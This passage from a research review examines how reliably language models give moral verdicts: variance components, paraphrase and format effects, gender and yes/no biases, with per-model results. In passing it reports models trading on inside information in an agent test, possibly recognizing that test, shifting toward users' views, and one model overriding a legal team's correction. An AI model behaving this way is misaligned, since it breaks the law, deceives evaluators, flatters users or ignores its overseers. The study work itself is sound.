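For A, only the total number of runs matters. For B, a hundredfold increase in runs does not reduce the error, while spreading the original 500 runs over more wordings cuts it by more than four-fifths. Using 500 wordings once each would cut it slightly further, but the researcher could no longer separate the variance between wordings from the variance between repeated runs.

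These figures treat B's variance components as known, but five wordings are too few to estimate them well. The estimates of 0.186 and 0.089 add up to 0.275, and the variance of a yes/no verdict can't exceed 0.25. A standard 95% interval for B's average rate across all possible wordings would run from 0.06 to above 1. Treating the 500 runs as independent would give an interval of 0.56 to 0.64.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) simulated 200 studies of models grading texts, with three phrasings per study. The average estimate of the phrasing variance was 0.365, close to the true value of 0.362. But with so few phrasings, the estimate from any one study can still be far off.

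In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had models judge pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models answered better. Ordinary 95% intervals based on one judge and one prompt don't account for differences in wording or between judges. They were reasonably accurate with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained the average over all the judges and prompts only 78% of the time. More data narrowed the intervals around the result for one judge and one prompt, which could be far from the overall average.

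More runs are worthwhile when sampling noise is the larger component. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that it usually is when two models answer the same benchmark questions, because differences in question difficulty partly cancel out. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, averaging over many answers reduced the standard error of the difference between two models from 4 percentage points to between 1 and 2. Those comparisons hold the prompt fixed, so they do not measure how much rewording it would change the result.

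### Crossed designs and generalizability theory

A moral survey can vary the case, the wording and the order of the options, and repeat each combination several times. If every case appears in every wording and both orders, the design is crossed. The score of one run is then a sum of effects:

score = overall average + case + wording + order + case × wording + case × order + wording × order + case × wording × order + run.

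A wording effect raises or lowers the rate of X in every case. The case × wording interaction is the additional effect a wording has on a particular case. For example, a template might make a model more willing to help the terminally ill mother die but less willing to tell a white lie. If the effects are independent, their variances add, and a researcher can estimate each variance by comparing averages over different parts of the design.

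This is the approach of generalizability theory, which psychologist Lee Cronbach, Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser introduced in 1963. It treats any measurement as a sample from all the measurements a researcher could have made, and uses the term "facets" for the conditions that vary, such as wording and order. A first study estimates the variance due to each facet and interaction. A calculation called a decision study then predicts the error of other designs by dividing each of these variances by the number of conditions it is averaged over, as in the table for models A and B.

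The effect of an interaction depends on what the researcher wants to know. Suppose a survey has 100 cases, five wordings and ten runs of each combination, with variances of 0.01 for wording, 0.05 for case × wording and 0.10 for runs. The error variance of the average rate over these 100 cases is

0.01/5 + 0.05/500 + 0.10/5,000 = 0.0021,

which is a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The wording effect accounts for almost all of it, so adding cases would not help. For a single case, the error variance is

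(0.01 + 0.05)/5 + 0.10/50 = 0.014,

or a standard error of about 12 points. The interaction nearly vanishes from the average because it pushes different cases in different directions, but it remains the largest source of error in each case. A survey can therefore measure a model's general tendency well and its verdict on assisted suicide badly.

*Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) also distinguishes relative from absolute reliability. Relative reliability is enough for ranking cases by how strongly a model favors X, because a wording that raises every rate by the same amount leaves the ranking unchanged. Determining whether a rate is above one half requires absolute reliability, since the same wording could push the rate over that threshold.

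Not every design can separate all of these effects. Paraphrases written for a chemical leak can't be reused for a conversation about privacy, so wording is nested within the case, and its effect can't be separated from its interaction with the case. Changes to sentence structure are easier to cross with cases. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026) presents ethical scenarios to several models in logically equivalent sentence forms, with 30 runs per combination. A researcher could estimate the interactions from its 39,975 valid decisions.

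### Estimates for language models

*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) comes closest to a full analysis of this kind. Hung asked eight models about 15 outcomes that could affect them, such as being shut down or losing human oversight. Each question appeared in five formats, with five repetitions. In one format, for example, models had to choose between two outcomes, and in another they had to give the rate at which they would trade one for the other. Three models gave too few usable answers, so the analysis covers the other five.

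The variance of a model's preferences that persisted across formats was 0.028. The variance that depended on the combination of model, format and outcome was 0.196, and the variance between repetitions was 0.328. These figures give a generalizability coefficient, the share of variance in a model's measured ranking of the outcomes that would reappear with new formats and new runs:

0.028 / (0.028 + 0.196/5 + 0.328/25) = 0.35.

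Doubling the repetitions would raise the coefficient to 0.38, and doubling the formats to 0.52. Even unlimited repetitions would raise it only to 0.42, although repetitions were the largest source of noise in a single measurement. Reaching 0.80, a common standard for decisions about individuals, would take about 38 formats.

Hung's formats differ more than paraphrases do, and some arguably ask different questions. The results for two formats correlated at 0.99 because one asked for a choice and the other asked the model to predict that choice. Adding formats this similar would not bring the improvement the formula predicts. Hung's results also concern models' stated preferences for themselves, so they apply to moral verdicts only by analogy.

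Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, come closer to moral questions. They gave 12 models ten questions from international values surveys, including whether abortion and homosexuality are justifiable. For each combination of model and question, they measured two standard deviations, one across ten runs of the same prompt and one across 30 prompts that varied the tone and the description of the respondent. The sum of the two exceeded the standard deviation between models in 49 of 117 usable combinations. In those cases, they conclude, running the survey once cannot reliably distinguish a model from the group average.

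The count of 49 is probably too high because Nguyen and Ahmad added standard deviations, whereas for independent sources the variances should be added. If both sources had a standard deviation of 0.6, the sum would be 1.2 but the correct combined figure would be 0.85, so a difference of 1.0 between models would be smaller than the first figure and larger than the second. Nguyen and Ahmad describe their sum as a deliberately conservative upper bound. They also asked each of the 30 prompts only once, so for models such as GPT-4o, which ran at its default temperature, the prompt figure includes sampling noise that the correction by Libert and colleagues would subtract.

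In other studies, the prompt explained very little of the variance. In *EconEvals* (2025), a test of how patient models are in economic choices, the choice among six models explained 97.9% of the variance and the prompt 0.31%, but the 36 prompts differed only in the names of people. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Messing found that prompt terms contributed 2.7% of the variance in the average score. He had excluded a fifth prompt that did not ask for a letter and led to many cut-off answers. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised the prompts' share to 70%.

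A wording component therefore describes a model together with a particular set of wordings. It also depends on the outcome measured. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, prompts explained 36% of the variance in originality but 4% of the variance in the number of ideas. Many tests of values do not estimate this component. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, lists questions, runs and prompts as separate sources of variance but does not measure the variance from prompts.

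### Nine models and three dilemmas

The main experiment by Libert and colleagues crossed five paraphrases with five levels of stakes to measure the effects of wording, stakes and sampling separately. It tested nine models on three scenarios: the chemical leak, the elderly customer's upgrade and the question about the financial service's data policy. In each scenario, a scripted history leads up to a single decision about whether to take a specified action, X.

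At the chemical site, the possible harm rises from a contained breach to the poisoning of a wildlife reserve and a school. In the financial scenario, the customer asks first about names and email addresses and eventually about medical records.

Each scenario also had three versions. The first is a dilemma in which either action is defensible. The other two add information that makes one action explicitly permitted and better for everyone involved. In one of these versions of the financial scenario, the customer cites the law that authorizes disclosure, so the model should answer. In the other, the internal documents contain errors, so the model should only link to the published policy.

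The dilemma version has 25 combinations of paraphrase and stakes, with 100 runs each. The resolved versions have 50 combinations, with 20 runs each. This gives 3,500 runs per scenario and 10,500 per model. All runs used a temperature of 0.7, and a temperature sweep in the same paper shows that a different setting could have changed the rates considerably.

### Monotonicity, decisiveness and Pareto viability

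Besides stability, the experiment scores three properties. Monotonicity, M, measures whether the verdict rate moves in one direction as the stakes rise. It divides the net change in the rate between the lowest and highest stakes by the total size of the changes from each level to the next, then corrects for noise. If the average rates at five levels are 0.2, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, the net change is 0.6 and the total is 0.8, for a ratio of 0.75. The correction raises M to 0.83. It assumes that all levels have the same true rate, so it raises M too much when the true rate changes by this much. A model whose rate never changes gets an M of 1.

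The decisiveness score, D, measures how far the rates lie from one half:

D = 1 − 4 × the average of p̄(1 − p̄) over the levels of stakes.

D is 0 if the rate is 0.5 at every level, 0.64 if it is 0.9, and 1 if it is 0 or 1. Because the rates are averages over paraphrases, models A and B would both score 0.04. If D were calculated for each paraphrase and then averaged, A would still score 0.04, but B would score 0.64.

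S and D partly overlap, although Libert and colleagues describe S, M and D as orthogonal, meaning that they measure separate things. The between-wording variance is part of p̄(1 − p̄), so a model with low stability must also lose decisiveness, and a wording problem counts twice in the overall score. With B's spread between wordings, no model could have a D above 0.40.

Pareto viability, P, uses only the resolved versions. It equals 2c − 1, where c is the share of runs on those versions in which the model selects the better action. A perfect model scores 1. A model that always takes X, or takes it with the same probability in both resolved versions, scores 0 because the two versions call for opposite actions.

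The overall score is the geometric mean of the four, with a negative P counted as zero:

C = (S × M × D × P)^(1/4).

If A and B ignored the stakes in the dilemma but handled the resolved versions perfectly, A would score 0.45 and B 0.30, while a weighted coin would score 0.

### Results for the nine models

| Model | Chemical leak, C | Financial service, C | Elderly customer, C | Average C | Largest paraphrase spread (points) |
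|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 88 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 99 |
| Llama 3.3 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 73 |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 46 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 75 |
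| GPT-5.4 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 97 |

A good score in one scenario did not predict a good score in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on the chemical leak and 0.21 on the financial service. With only three scenarios, the averages depend too much on the choice of scenario to be used for ranking the models, and Libert and colleagues warn against using them that way.

The last column gives the largest difference between paraphrases at a single level of stakes. Even a 99-point difference can come from a small effect of wording. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade to the elderly customer in 96% of runs at the lowest price and 2% at the highest. When a rate falls that steeply, paraphrases that shift the tipping point by one price level could produce rates near 0% and near 100% at the same price. S is a better summary than the largest difference because it averages over all five levels,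 which makes it less sensitive to a single extreme.

Rates seldom moved back and forth as the stakes rose. M was below 0.9 in only five of 27 combinations of model and scenario, including Llama 3.3 in the financial scenario, where it was 0.57.

Low decisiveness was more common. In the financial scenario, the six models with rates around one half all had a D below 0.20. A model with the same rate at every level has a D below 0.20 if that rate is between about 28% and 72%. Of the two models with the highest overall scores in this scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always answered the customer's question, while Kimi K2.6 followed its instruction to hold back in 85% to 90% of runs.

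Sonnet's firmness was a drawback in the resolved versions, where its P was only 0.43. If it always disclosed the information when that was right, it held back in only 43% of the runs where disclosure was wrong. In some of those runs, it insisted on giving the customer details from the internal documents even after the legal team had said the documents contained errors.

GPT-5.4 had the reverse pattern in the financial scenario. Its S, M and D were all low, but its P was 1.0, so it chose the better action in practically every run once added information resolved the dilemma. This helps with the question that model A's verdict rates left open, because a weighted coin, or a model that could not follow the scenario, would not have responded so consistently to that information. Mistral Large, GLM 5.1 and Llama 3.3 behaved more like a coin here, with low scores for both decisiveness and Pareto viability.

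GPT-5.4's divided verdicts are still a poor measure of moral uncertainty, because its low S means the rates changed with the paraphrase. A model with a low D, a high P and a high S would be a better candidate. Its verdicts would be evenly divided in every wording of the dilemma and nearly unanimous once the reasons favored one side. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* includes a similar check, in which flip rates rose sharply when the patients' values were reversed rather than reworded.

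The scoring explains why Libert and colleagues worry about producing rigid rule-followers. A model that always takes the same action scores 1 on stability, monotonicity and decisiveness, and loses points only on Pareto viability. If it makes an exception whenever someone in authority grants explicit permission, it can get a perfect score even if the stakes never affect its choice. Several of the smaller models scored high on the chemical leak by making the same choice however severe the potential harm. Libert and colleagues consider those scores legitimate, but advise against using C as a training target until someone has tested what models learn from it.

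The resolved versions also depend on judgments about who has the authority to settle a question, which some readers may dispute. Each scenario ends in one scripted decision, so the results do not show what a model would do if it could ask a question first or propose a third option.

### A hidden policy or none

Libert and colleagues offer two explanations for the instability. The model may have a hidden policy that its verdicts reflect with errors that depend on the wording. Competing training objectives or limited moral reasoning might cause these errors. Alternatively, the model may have no policy beyond its verdicts for each wording, because a system that predicts the next token always responds to the surface of the text.

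The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If there is a hidden policy, developers could train models to give the same verdict across paraphrases, and researchers could estimate the policy by averaging over many wordings. If there is none, that average only describes the wordings that were tested. Libert and colleagues argue that training on outputs would then be insufficient in principle, so developers would have to restrict how and where they deploy the model.

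The variance components fit both explanations equally well, since B's 0.186 could be error around a policy or the absence of one. The interaction between wording and case is more informative. If a policy exists, changing the case should move the rates for all wordings in the same direction, even from different starting levels. Without a policy, a higher price might make a model less likely to recommend the upgrade in one paraphrase and more likely in another. M cannot detect this interaction because it averages rates over the paraphrases, but the experiment's grid of five paraphrases by five levels of stakes, with 100 runs in each cell, is well suited to measuring it.

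*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) provides some evidence for an underlying policy. GPT-4o wrote two alternative versions of each of 16 moral dilemmas, leaving the options and the seven-point answer scale unchanged. Five models then rated the original and both alternatives. For every model, the ranking of dilemmas by rating correlated at 0.87 or higher between the original and each alternative, so differences between the dilemmas clearly outweighed the interaction between dilemma and wording. Because the test used only two rewordings of each dilemma and kept the options identical, the result may not carry over to full paraphrases like those of Libert and colleagues.

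## Which changes of wording are morally irrelevant

Changes in a model's verdicts between wordings show that the verdicts are arbitrary only if every wording describes the same case. If one paraphrase makes the chemical leak sound certain and another makes it sound doubtful, a model that intervenes more often on the first may be responding to the facts rather than the phrasing, though the variance between wordings would be the same either way.

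### The criterion

A change to a prompt is morally irrelevant if it gives no reason for a different verdict on any defensible moral view. Libert and colleagues require a model's verdicts to stay the same when the morally relevant features of a situation are unchanged, and to be sensitive to changes in those features. An example in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026) shows why sensitivity matters. A person who has promised to meet a friend for coffee should normally go, but not if she learns on the way that her child has had a medical emergency.

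The criterion sets a low bar, since a detail is relevant if it matters under even one defensible moral view. Strict utilitarians think an agent's intentions make no difference to whether an act is right, but under many other moral theories they do, so a detail about intent is relevant. A model that consistently follows the utilitarian view may still ignore that detail. A relevant change therefore permits a different verdict but does not always require one, while an irrelevant change should not affect the verdict rate.

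A change of wording can also matter because it gives evidence about the facts of the case. A company's name is no reason to trade on inside information, but a name like "Teachers' Pension Fund" suggests who would bear the losses. Researchers therefore have to consider what a reasonable reader would infer from the new words, as well as what the words mean.

| Change | Example | When it could be a reason for another verdict |
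|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | A colon becomes a dash | Almost never |
| Company name | "Norwick Capital" becomes "Teachers' Pension Fund" | When the name suggests who gains or loses |
| Synonym with a moral tone | "takes the medicine" becomes "steals the medicine" | When the new word implies a fact, such as a lack of permission |
| Narrator's gender | A man tells the story instead of a woman | Rarely, as when the case concerns a place in a women's shelter |
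| First or third person | "Should I report him?" becomes "Should she report him?" | When it changes how far the reader can trust the account |
| Detail about intent | "gave the wrong dose" becomes "deliberately gave the wrong dose" | On most moral views |

The synonym is the hardest of these to classify. If the case already says that the pharmacist refused permission, "steals" adds only the narrator's disapproval. Tennant and colleagues count a user's stated moral view as irrelevant, because a model should offer the best arguments available whatever the user hopes to hear. In their experiment, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models moved toward the user's view by an average of 2% to 6.5% of the rating scale, while Claude Opus 4.6 showed no significant shift. An opinion without an argument, from someone asking for advice, is weak evidence about what is right, though one could defend a small shift because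 disagreement is a reason for less confidence.

Changing an account from first to third person may be morally relevant, even though it looks purely grammatical, because a first-person account is testimony from an interested party. The same doubt applies to the point-of-view changes that van Nuenen and Sachdeva made to accounts of everyday conflicts.

### Making and checking paraphrases

Mechanical edits are the safest because a reader can check the template once, even if a program uses it to replace one separator with another in 50,000 prompts. But a template can still change the question. One supposedly trivial edit in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) changes "better for autonomous driving" to "better for you", which a model could reasonably take as a question about its own preferences.

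Language models can rewrite sentences more freely, but they make mistakes. Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026), in *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*, had Llama 3.3 70B convert sentences from "I" to "you", "he", "she" and other subjects. They found errors, so they checked and corrected all 3,850 converted sentences by hand. They also removed ambiguities the conversion had created. For example, when a male caregiver had a male patient, "he keeps him healthy" no longer showed who was caring for whom, so they named the patient Smith and made the same edit in every version.

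A full paraphrase is riskier because it changes every sentence. Suppose a model enters the intervention code at the chemical site in 10% of runs when the evidence of a spill is circumstantial, and in 90% when it is conclusive. A paraphrasing model writes five versions of the circumstantial case. Four keep the evidence circumstantial, but the fifth makes it sound more conclusive by replacing "readings suggest" with "readings show".

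| | Five faithful paraphrases | One paraphrase alters the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rates of intervention | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 |
| Marginal entropy (bits) | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| Within-form entropy (bits) | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Between-form divergence (bits) | 0 | 0.36 |

Changing one verb produces 43% of the total entropy. A researcher who assumed the paraphrases were equivalent would conclude that the model's verdicts depend on phrasing, when they changed with the strength of the evidence.

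An audit can catch paraphrases that accidentally change a morally relevant fact. The researcher first lists the facts that any moral view might use: who is affected, how badly, how likely the harm is, what the agent knows and intends, and who has given permission. Independent readers then compare each paraphrase with the list. To see how many errors the readers miss, the researcher includes a few paraphrases that change the facts deliberately.

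The readers should finish judging the paraphrases before anyone sees the model's verdicts. Any two paraphrases differ in some nuance, so a researcher who inspects only those with unusual verdict rates will always find a difference that seems to explain the rates. Discarding those paraphrases would make the model look more stable than it is.

Libert and colleagues describe no independent check of their paraphrases, so some of the 99-point shift they found could come from unintended differences in meaning. Comparing models would help to find these differences. If one paraphrase raises the rate of intervention in all nine models, a reader should check whether it changed a fact. Agreement between models would not prove that it had, because models can also share a bias.

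### Separators and question marks

Oh and Demberg tested changes that are close to trivial. Their cases come from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must kill one of two groups. They gave each of four open models about 50,000 cases, changed the prompt in several ways and counted how often the verdict differed from the one on the original prompt.

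| Change to the prompt | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double bars between sections | 25.4% | 11.5% | 28.2% | 10.9% |
| Triple hash signs between sections | 21.7% | 12.3% | 28.5% | 11.4% |
| Final instruction put as a question | 69.0% | 8.8% | 30.2% | 11.3% |
| "Better for you" | 14.5% | 10.7% | 36.0% | 13.9% |
| Order never to begin an answer with "I" | 87.2% | 6.2% | 34.1% | 11.7% |

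Oh and Demberg sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and don't report how often answers change when the original prompt is repeated, so even a robust model might not score the 0% they expect for every edit. A model that selects its preferred option in 94% of runs gives different answers in 11% of pairs of runs. Llama 3.1 70B has nearly the same flip rate for every edit except "better for you", as it would if sampling noise alone caused those flips. The formatting may therefore have had no effect on this model.

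Sampling noise cannot explain Llama 2 7B's disagreement rates of 69.0% and 87.2%, because two runs with the same verdict rate disagree at most half the time.

The noise floor matters even more for the study's strictest measure, the share of cases on which all 16 versions of the prompt gave the same verdict. That share was 12.6% for Llama 3.1 70B and at most 1.3% for the other three models. A model with a 94% preference on every case and no sensitivity to the prompt would reach only 37%. Llama 3.1 70B is still well below that, and relabeling or reordering the options affected it more than the edits in the table did.

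Oh and Demberg also gave the models a clear choice between killing a group and sparing it. They report high accuracy across prompts, which suggests the models could generally follow the instructions. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, so their flip rates are a poor guide to current systems.

### Nine surface changes to one scenario

Libert and colleagues separated the effects of several surface changes in the published insider-trading scenario. They changed seven things:

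- the name of the AI system
- the name of the company
- the name of the AI's manager
- the name and ticker symbol of the traded stock
- the formatting of the agent's environment
- the names of the agent's software tools
- the wording and sentence structure

Two further classes combined changes. One altered both the tool names and the wording, and the other altered everything. Libert and colleagues ran each variant 300 times per model at a temperature of 0.7.

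| Model | Difference between highest and lowest rates of illegal trading (points) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88.7 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 71.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 48.7 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5, GPT-OSS 120B | 0 |

Llama 3.3 70B never traded illegally under some company names and did so in 88.7% of runs under others. All nine classes of change had a statistically significant effect on its behavior. Across the four models that traded, Cramér's V between variant and verdict was 0.11 to 0.16 for the stock, the tools, the AI and the manager, 0.20 to 0.25 for the company name and the formatting, and above 0.53 for wording and the combinations that included it.

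These differences are far too large to be sampling noise. If ten variants all had a true rate of 50%, the highest and lowest measured rates would differ by about nine points on average from sampling noise alone. The weaker effects are less certain, because rates also varied when the same researchers repeated an unchanged test.

Some of the nine classes are safer examples of irrelevance than others. A ticker symbol carries almost no moral information, but a harmless-sounding tool name may suggest that using the tool is allowed. Libert and colleagues cite earlier research in which more benign tool names made models more likely to take dangerous actions. Company names could carry associations too. Testing many invented names would show whether the effect depends on what a name suggests or occurs even between names that suggest nothing.

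Three models never traded illegally in 27,000 runs. Every variant kept the structure of the published test, so the models may have refused because they firmly oppose insider trading or because they recognized the test. One way to find out would be to make the inside tip public before the agent acts, so that the trade becomes legal. A model that understood the case should then be willing to trade, while one that had learned to refuse the test might still refuse.

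Newer models from two of the same developers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had the largest differences between paraphrases on the unpublished scenarios. This is consistent with models recognizing the published test. But they may also be firmer on clear cases, since insider trading is plainly illegal and the unpublished scenarios were dilemmas.

### Gender and pronouns

Fernandes and colleagues started with 550 first-person claims about what someone deserves, such as a raise for hard work. Half were labeled "fair" and half "unfair", based on an existing dataset's annotations. They wrote 27 versions of each claim, varying the genders, pronouns and numbers of people, and asked nine models at temperature zero to classify them.

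Every model judged claims about women to be fair more often than claims about men. The difference ranged from 2.4 percentage points in the smallest DeepSeek model to 14.0 in Gemma 2 27B. GPT-4o mini judged claims about non-binary people to be fair 9.8 points more often than claims about men. The paper gives this gap as 29.5 points for both Llama 3.1 8B and Grok 4 Fast, so one of the two figures may be a copying error.

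All nine models also judged third-person claims fair more often than second-person ones, by as much as 36.3 points in Llama 3.2 3B. This comparison is harder to interpret because "you" does not show gender as "she" does, so Fernandes and colleagues added phrases such as "as a woman" to the second-person versions. "You, as a woman, deserve a raise" can sound as if gender were part of the justification, which might lead a model to judge the claim unfair. Grok judged third-person claims about one woman fair 17 points more often than second-person ones, and the added phrase could explain some of that gap. Comparing "as a man" with "as a woman" is safer because both versions contain the phrase.

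Few moral views would treat a worker's gender as a reason to change the verdict on a claim to, say, a raise for hard work, so most of the gender effect meets the criterion for an arbitrary effect. The effect is also systematic. When Fernandes and colleagues ranked the versions by how strongly each model favored them, the rankings from Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B correlated at about 0.95.

### Changes that ought to matter

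A model could pass every test of irrelevant changes by ignoring the case. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, ran the opposite test, using changes that psychologists have found to shift human judgments. From the 680 hard cases in the MoralChoice survey, they kept those in which annotators agreed that exactly one action broke a moral rule. GPT-4o then wrote up to three variations of each case. One spelled out the good that breaking the rule would do, another described the victims' suffering vividly, and the third replaced strangers with family or others close to the agent. After a manual review, 302 cases had at least one usable variation.

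The effect of each variation on the marginal action likelihood of breaking the rule was measured using 60 answers per case at a temperature of 1. Nearly all of the 22 models became more likely to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that usually obeyed the rules shifted about as much as the others. On average, spelling out the benefits had the largest effect.

In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the cases, close relationships produced the largest shift (12.2 points), followed by vivid suffering (10.5) and explicit benefits (8.3). Models that agreed with people on the original cases did not necessarily respond to the changes as people did. GPT-4o mini matched the survey on 65% of the original cases, and OpenHermes, an older Mistral-based model, matched it on 35%. Yet OpenHermes's shifts correlated more closely with human shifts than GPT-4o mini's did, both for explicit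 benefits (0.52 versus 0.40) and for vivid suffering (0.61 versus 0.50).

In this kind of test, keeping the same verdict after a change of wording can be a fault, but only if the change is morally relevant. A change is not morally relevant just because it shifts human judgment. Replacing strangers with relatives meets the criterion because many people think that family ties justify some rule-breaking, although a consistently impartial model could ignore the change. Vivid language is more doubtful. "Terrified screams" may show how badly the victims are suffering, or may only make known suffering harder to ignore. Stating the benefits explicitly is relevant if the original case left them out, but otherwise it repeats a known fact.

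The experiment also has no control with morally irrelevant changes of wording, as Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge. Random effects of wording should mostly cancel across hundreds of cases, so the steady movement toward breaking the rules is evidence of a real response. But all the added text favored breaking the rules, so a model that leaned toward whichever option had more words in its favor would produce the same result.

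Tennant and colleagues tested both morally irrelevant and morally relevant changes in 48,000 simulated conversations with four models about 200 dilemmas. In some, the user added a remark about the weather, and in others, a new practical constraint that counted against the model's advice. For example, after a model advised exposing a resort's unethical practices, the user might reply that they had no internet access and were leaving in two hours. A second model rated the final advice from −1 (definitely do not act) to 1 (definitely act).

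A remark about the weather had no effect, while the new constraints moved the average rating by as much as 0.66. Claude Opus 4.6 responded less, and on dilemmas for AI agents it moved by only 0.15 when the new consideration favored acting. The difference between the effects of the weather remark and the constraints is better evidence of sensitivity to reasons than either result alone. But a remark about the weather is easy to ignore, and the constraints always opposed the model's advice, so a model that gave way to any objection would also have appeared sensitive to reasons. An irrelevant objection of similar length would be a stricter control.

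The same models were less consistent when only the presentation changed. Swapping the order of the arguments for and against an action reversed the advice in 13% to 22% of cases, and putting both in one message instead of two reversed it in 10% to 24%. The study used temperature zero and one seed, and it reports no noise floor. Scoring errors may explain some of the reversals, since the rating model exactly matched human ratings on only 86% of a sample. They are unlikely to explain all of them, because all four models leaned significantly toward the later argument when the arguments came in separate messages.

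### Before calling the divergence noise

Before treating between-form divergence as noise, a researcher must show that the forms pose the same case. To do this, the researcher lists the features held constant and has readers who have not seen the verdicts check the forms against that list. The divergence must also be greater than repeated runs of a single form would produce, and it should remain when any one form is left out. In the chemical leak example, leaving out the fifth paraphrase would reduce the divergence from 0.36 bits to zero.

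The researcher should also test a change that every plausible moral view treats as important and that alters about as much text as the paraphrases do. Suppose that paraphrases move a model's rate of recommending the upgrade to the elderly customer by 40 points, and raising the price from the lowest level to the highest moves it by 60. The model then responds to the price, but wording adds a large error. If the higher price moves the rate by only 5 points, there is little evidence that the model is making a judgment that wording could disturb.

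A morally irrelevant effect may be a systematic bias rather than noise. A preference for one gender shifts verdicts in that gender's favor every time, whereas wording effects that differ from case to case mostly cancel in an average. If every case in a survey has a male narrator, adding more such cases will not remove the bias, and if half have female narrators, the bias will not show up in the average.

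## Separating the judgment from option order, answer word and label

Suppose someone describes the terminally ill mother's request to a model and asks, "Do you approve of helping her die? Answer yes or no." If the model answers "yes", it endorses helping her, but it also writes the word "yes" and selects the option printed first. A model biased toward that word, or toward whichever option came first, could give the same answer without favoring help. Repeating the question or paraphrasing the story would not reveal this, because the answer format would stay the same.

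Response-form bias is a model's tendency to favor a particular answer word, option position or label, or to answer affirmatively, regardless of the case's content. Oh and Demberg found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that the way the options were presented had confounded earlier findings about models' moral judgments.

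### "No" to both questions

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared language models with a representative US sample of 285 people on 22 cases. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, and nine were collective action problems, in which self-interest conflicts with the good of a group. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) lists the models as GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1.

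In the dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did. This omission bias could reflect a moral view, since many people believe that doing harm is worse than allowing it. But it could also reflect a preference for the word "no", which is the answer that endorses inaction when a question asks whether to act.

A second study, with 474 people, tested this by rewording the questions so that the opposite answer stood for the same decision. Most models leaned toward "no" in both wordings, so their advice depended on the wording. A model with this bias might answer "no" when a user asks whether to report a colleague and also when the user asks whether to keep quiet. People did not show the bias. A third study, with 491 people and everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts, found both biases again. Cheung and colleagues named GPT-4o as an exception to the "no" bias in an earlier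 version of their paper.

The fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version fine-tuned for chat had both biases. The version with no fine-tuning and Centaur, which was fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, had neither. Cheung and colleagues conclude that the biases probably come from fine-tuning models as chatbots. However, the comparison covers only one model family and does not show which part of the fine-tuning causes the biases.

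Asking two opposite questions shows that something besides the judgment affected the answers, but doesn't identify it. Answering "no" to both could come from a bias toward that word or its position among the options. It could also reflect real moral uncertainty, since someone who is uncertain might neither approve of an action nor oppose it.

### The flip pair

In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Haonan Huang of Princeton University varies these possible causes independently. The study uses 20 dilemmas, 19 of them taken word for word from Cheung and colleagues. In each dilemma, one course of action does harm or breaks a moral rule for the greater good, and the other keeps to the rule. Huang tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families in 23 configurations with various reasoning settings. The models gave 1.35 million answers, each in a fresh conversation at temperature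 1. Some models refused to answer two dilemmas about a vet, so the main analysis covers the other 18.

The basic unit is the flip pair, two questions that pose the same decision but differ in one feature of the response. "Do you approve of helping her?" and "Do you oppose helping her?" form such a pair. "Yes" favors helping in one question, and "no" favors helping in the other. Let p₊ be the probability that the model favors the rule-breaking course when "yes" stands for it, and p₋ the probability when "no" stands for it. Then

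z = p₊ + p₋ − 1 and b = p₊ − p₋.

Here z estimates the model's stance, its leaning on the case apart from the answer format, and b measures its bias toward answering "yes". Both range from −1 to 1.

| Model | "Yes" to approve | "Yes" to oppose | p₊ | p₋ | z | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistently in favor | 100% | 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tosses a fair coin | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
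| Always says "no" | 0% | 0% | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Mild support, strong pull to "yes" | 90% | 70% | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

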